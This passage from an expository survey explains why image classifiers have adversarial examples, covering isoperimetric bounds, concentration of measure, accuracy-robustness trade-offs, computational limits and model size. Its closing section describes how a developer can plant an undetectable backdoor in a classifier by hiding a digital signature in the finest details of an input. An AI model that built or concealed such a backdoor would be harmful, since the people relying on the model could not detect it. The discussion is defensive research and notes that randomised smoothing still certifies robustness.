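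Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors that PGD could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the two were close for most test images. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the linear model predicted an error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found one much closer, at 0.024.

In all five networks tested, including an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the noisy copies themselves were already almost as far from errors as the isoperimetric bound allows for their error rate. Adversarial training increased that distance mainly by reducing the number of errors in noise. This is evidence that it removed vulnerabilities well beyond the ball used in training.

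The same network did much worse than an ordinary one on other disturbances. Under the most severe change of contrast, the ordinary network's accuracy was 85.7% and the adversarially trained network's was 55.3%. This gap is much larger than the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on unaltered images could explain. The result is consistent with the theorem, because the inequality for noisy copies limits only errors under that noise, not errors on images with less contrast.

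The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was an exception because it resisted small changes but was no more accurate on noisy images. It applies a threshold to faint pixel values, which makes it very different from a linear classifier. Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that only masked gradients, and none improved accuracy on noisy images. Measuring accuracy on noisy images can therefore be a simple check on a claimed defence.

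Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, seem at first to contradict this. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and measured the size of a successful attack on each image. They then tried 2,000 random changes of up to ten times that size, which mostly failed to fool the networks.

The linear comparison predicts the same result. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change ten times as long as the attack typically moves the image only 0.18 of the attack's length along the attack's direction. Random changes of this size would cross a flat boundary less than once in ten million tries. A network can therefore have adversarial examples near almost every image and still pass a long test with random noise of this size.

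Sutton and colleagues found that training with noise hardly lowered vulnerability and greatly reduced accuracy, while Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement. Both found adversarial training more effective or more necessary than training with noise. Learning to handle noise is also hard. A network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

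### Theorems about every classifier

Some theorems cover whole classes of data distributions. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered images with n values between 0 and 1, which fill a cube in n dimensions. They assumed that each class has a limited density, at most U times that of images spread evenly over the cube. They took a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. A random image of that class is then misclassified, or lies within an L2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

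1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If the class were spread evenly, U would be 1, and more than 99.9% of its images would be vulnerable at ε = 1. Each image has 150,528 values, so the cube's diagonal is 388 long, and a change of size 1 is tiny by comparison.

The guarantee weakens quickly when images are less spread out. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube in which each value covers half its range. U is then 2^150,528, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, so the theorem would only predict that an attacker can turn one picture into another.

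The theorem has other limits. It counts a nearby image with a different label as an adversarial example even when that label is correct. Its guarantee is also weak for L∞ changes, which the main benchmarks use. Shafahi and colleagues found sets for which the L∞ guarantee is nearly as strong as it could be, so a better proof could not strengthen it much.

They also showed that high resolution alone does not cause the vulnerability. Replacing every MNIST pixel with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels gives the image four times as many values, but the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier only doubles, as does the L2 size of the image. Ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which was a failure of training, while adversarially trained networks followed the predicted doubling.

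CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks for enlarged MNIST digits, although the two kinds of image had almost the same number of values. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that varied photographs have a lower ceiling than digits, but they could not calculate either. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

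Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, replaced the cube with any distribution that has concentration of measure, meaning that every region holding half the probability lies close to almost all points. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, half of all inputs are within a small change of an error, and a second small change extends this to almost all inputs. For Gaussian data, each change is 2.33σ long, and 99% of inputs are within two such changes of an error.

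Their result also covers inputs made of n independent parts, where the attacker needs to change a number of parts proportional to √n, or on the order of 100 when n is 10,000. Shafahi and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to compute. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) rules this out for independent parts by giving an attack that finds adversarial examples efficiently. However, the pixels of a photograph are not independent, and neither are the words of a sentence.

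*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar geometry to the networks themselves, in this case convolutional networks with random weights, and cites earlier proofs for trained networks of depth two. This supports the first part of the conjecture that adversarial training only moves vulnerabilities, namely that a random network already has many adversarial examples. It does not show whether training then removes more of them than it adds.

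### How much room real images leave

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) distinguishes work that proves adversarial examples inevitable for concentrated data from work that measures how concentrated real datasets are. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues measured this by searching for a region that contains a small share of a dataset's images and has as few other images as possible within the attacker's reach. If a classifier made all its errors in that region, its error rate under attack would be the share of images in the region or within reach of it.

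They built the region by drawing boxes around dense clusters of images and taking everything outside the boxes. Prescott and colleagues later searched for regions with a flat boundary, as the Gaussian theory suggests. The table gives the share of test images in the region and the share either in it or within reach of it through L∞ changes.

| Dataset and largest change | Boxes: in region | Boxes: in or within reach | Flat boundary: in region | Flat boundary: in or within reach |
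|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 out of 255 | 5.94% | 18.13% | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 out of 255 | 5.28% | 28.83% | 5.19% | 7.34% |

The flat boundaries show that a classifier could have an error rate of about 5% on CIFAR-10 and about 6% under attack. The best network on RobustBench has an error rate of 6.4%, which rises to 24.7% under attack. Concentration of measure therefore explains about one percentage point of that 18-point gap.

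The choice of search also changed the conclusion for MNIST. The network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 10.7% under attack, close to the 2019 estimate of the limit, 8.3%. The search with flat boundaries gave an estimated limit below 2%, well below the network's error rate. On artificial Gaussian data, where the correct answer was 84.13%, the flat-boundary search gave 84.18%, while the search with boxes gave no useful estimate.

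Neither group trained a classifier with these error rates. The hypothetical classifier labels every image outside the region correctly and every image inside it incorrectly, so building it would require already knowing the true labels. Both papers leave open whether any learning algorithm could find it.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) shows in another way that an accurate and robust classifier can exist. In the four image datasets it examines, images of different classes are much farther apart than the distance an attacker is usually allowed to move an image. Suppose every cat image is at least 0.2 from every dog image in L∞, and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.03. An attacked cat image is then at most 0.03 from a real cat image and at least 0.17 from every dog image. A classifier that compared each input with every possible cat and dog image and chose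 the class of the nearest one would always be right. The paper also constructs neural networks that are highly accurate and robust on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such a solution.

The distances come from finite datasets, and larger datasets would contain closer pairs. The images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid suggest that at least a few pictures are not well separated from other classes at the usual limit.

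Even for well-separated pictures, a network has to learn the correct boundary from a limited number of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studies networks whose output never changes by more than the input does, which makes a guarantee of robustness easy to compute. It concludes that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that also work on new images, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal. Schmidt and colleagues' proof for Gaussian classes supports this conclusion.

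*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class packs most of its probability into a very small part of the input space. This agrees with Shafahi and colleagues' formula, in which the guarantee may not apply to a class with a very high density. Natural images plausibly meet the condition, since almost every random setting of the pixels looks like static. But meeting it doesn't ensure that a robust classifier exists, because two tightly packed classes could still lie next to each other.

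### Accuracy as the price

Even when a robust classifier exists, it may have to be less accurate on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues proved this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* for data with one strong feature and many weak ones, where an L∞ attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. Tramèr and Boneh later used the same kind of data to study conflicts between attacks.

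Let the strong feature be right 95% of the time, and consider a classifier that is 99% accurate on each class. In 5% of negative inputs, the strong feature wrongly points to the positive class. The classifier may err on only 1% of negative inputs, so it must answer "negative" on at least four fifths of these. An attacker can now reverse the weak features of a positive input. In 95% of cases the result looks exactly like those misleading negative inputs, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. In general, the limit is

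p/(1 − p) × δ

where p is the reliability of the strong feature and δ the error rate on unaltered inputs.

A classifier that used only the strong feature would be 95% accurate with or without the attack. Giving up four points of ordinary accuracy raises the limit on accuracy under attack from 19% to 95%. Adversarial training that found this classifier would remove many errors but create a few on inputs recognisable only by their weak features. The same trade-off could account for part of the accuracy lost in robust image networks, but well-separated classes do not make it unavoidable. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues add that the result depends on the definition of an error. In this example, the attacked positive input is indistinguishable from a genuine negative one, so one could argue that "negative" is now the right answer.

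### Finding and storing a robust classifier

Even if a classifier can be both accurate and robust, finding it could require too much computation. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* cites a proof by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) that, if a robust classifier exists, a relatively small training set contains enough information to find one. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, also shows that the search can take impossibly long.

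"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" constructs a task with two classes that a simple linear rule separates accurately. Some classifier for this task resists even large changes to the input. But no efficient algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as gradient descent largely does, can find a classifier that resists even small changes. On such a task, an ordinary network would stay vulnerable however long adversarial training continued, even though a robust classifier exists. The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard in the same way.

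The size of the network can also set a limit. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks that fit noisy training labels more closely than the true pattern in the data allows. They measured sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. With n training examples, d dimensions and p parameters, it must be at least of the order of

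√(nd/p)

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 values each. A network needs very roughly 60,000 parameters just to fit the labels, and the formula then gives √784 = 28. Reducing that value to 1 takes 784 times as many parameters, or about 47 million. These numbers illustrate proportions, not real thresholds, because the law omits constants and logarithmic factors. The law also assumes that the data satisfy a version of the isoperimetric inequality.

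This comes close to proving Christiano's guess that robust classification needs a larger network. A larger network may still not be robust, because the formula gives only the lowest possible sensitivity and ordinary training may end far above it. The result also does not apply to a network that does not fit the noise. Nakkiran's network for black and white images was robust until it began to fit the wrong labels, so a developer can sometimes keep a network robust by stopping training earlier instead of adding parameters.

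### Errors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can give a classifier a hidden adversarial example near every input. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

The developer first trains a normal classifier, then adds a step that changes its answer whenever the finest details of an input contain a valid signature for the rest of it. With a secret key, the developer can add a valid signature to any picture by making tiny changes. Someone without the key who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for certain networks with random weights, even full access to the weights would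 not help, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

If the normal classifier is robust, the altered one passes every efficient robustness test that the normal one passes. The before-and-after comparisons used to judge adversarial training would find no vulnerability in either. The result concerns deliberate sabotage and gives no reason to think that training produces such errors by accident. But it means that failed attacks alone can never establish that a network of unknown origin is robust.

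Robust classifiers and proofs of robustness remain possible in this setting. A user who receives such a network can apply randomised smoothing to it. The guarantee of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter requires no assumptions about the underlying network, so it holds within the certified distance even if the developer planted a backdoor.
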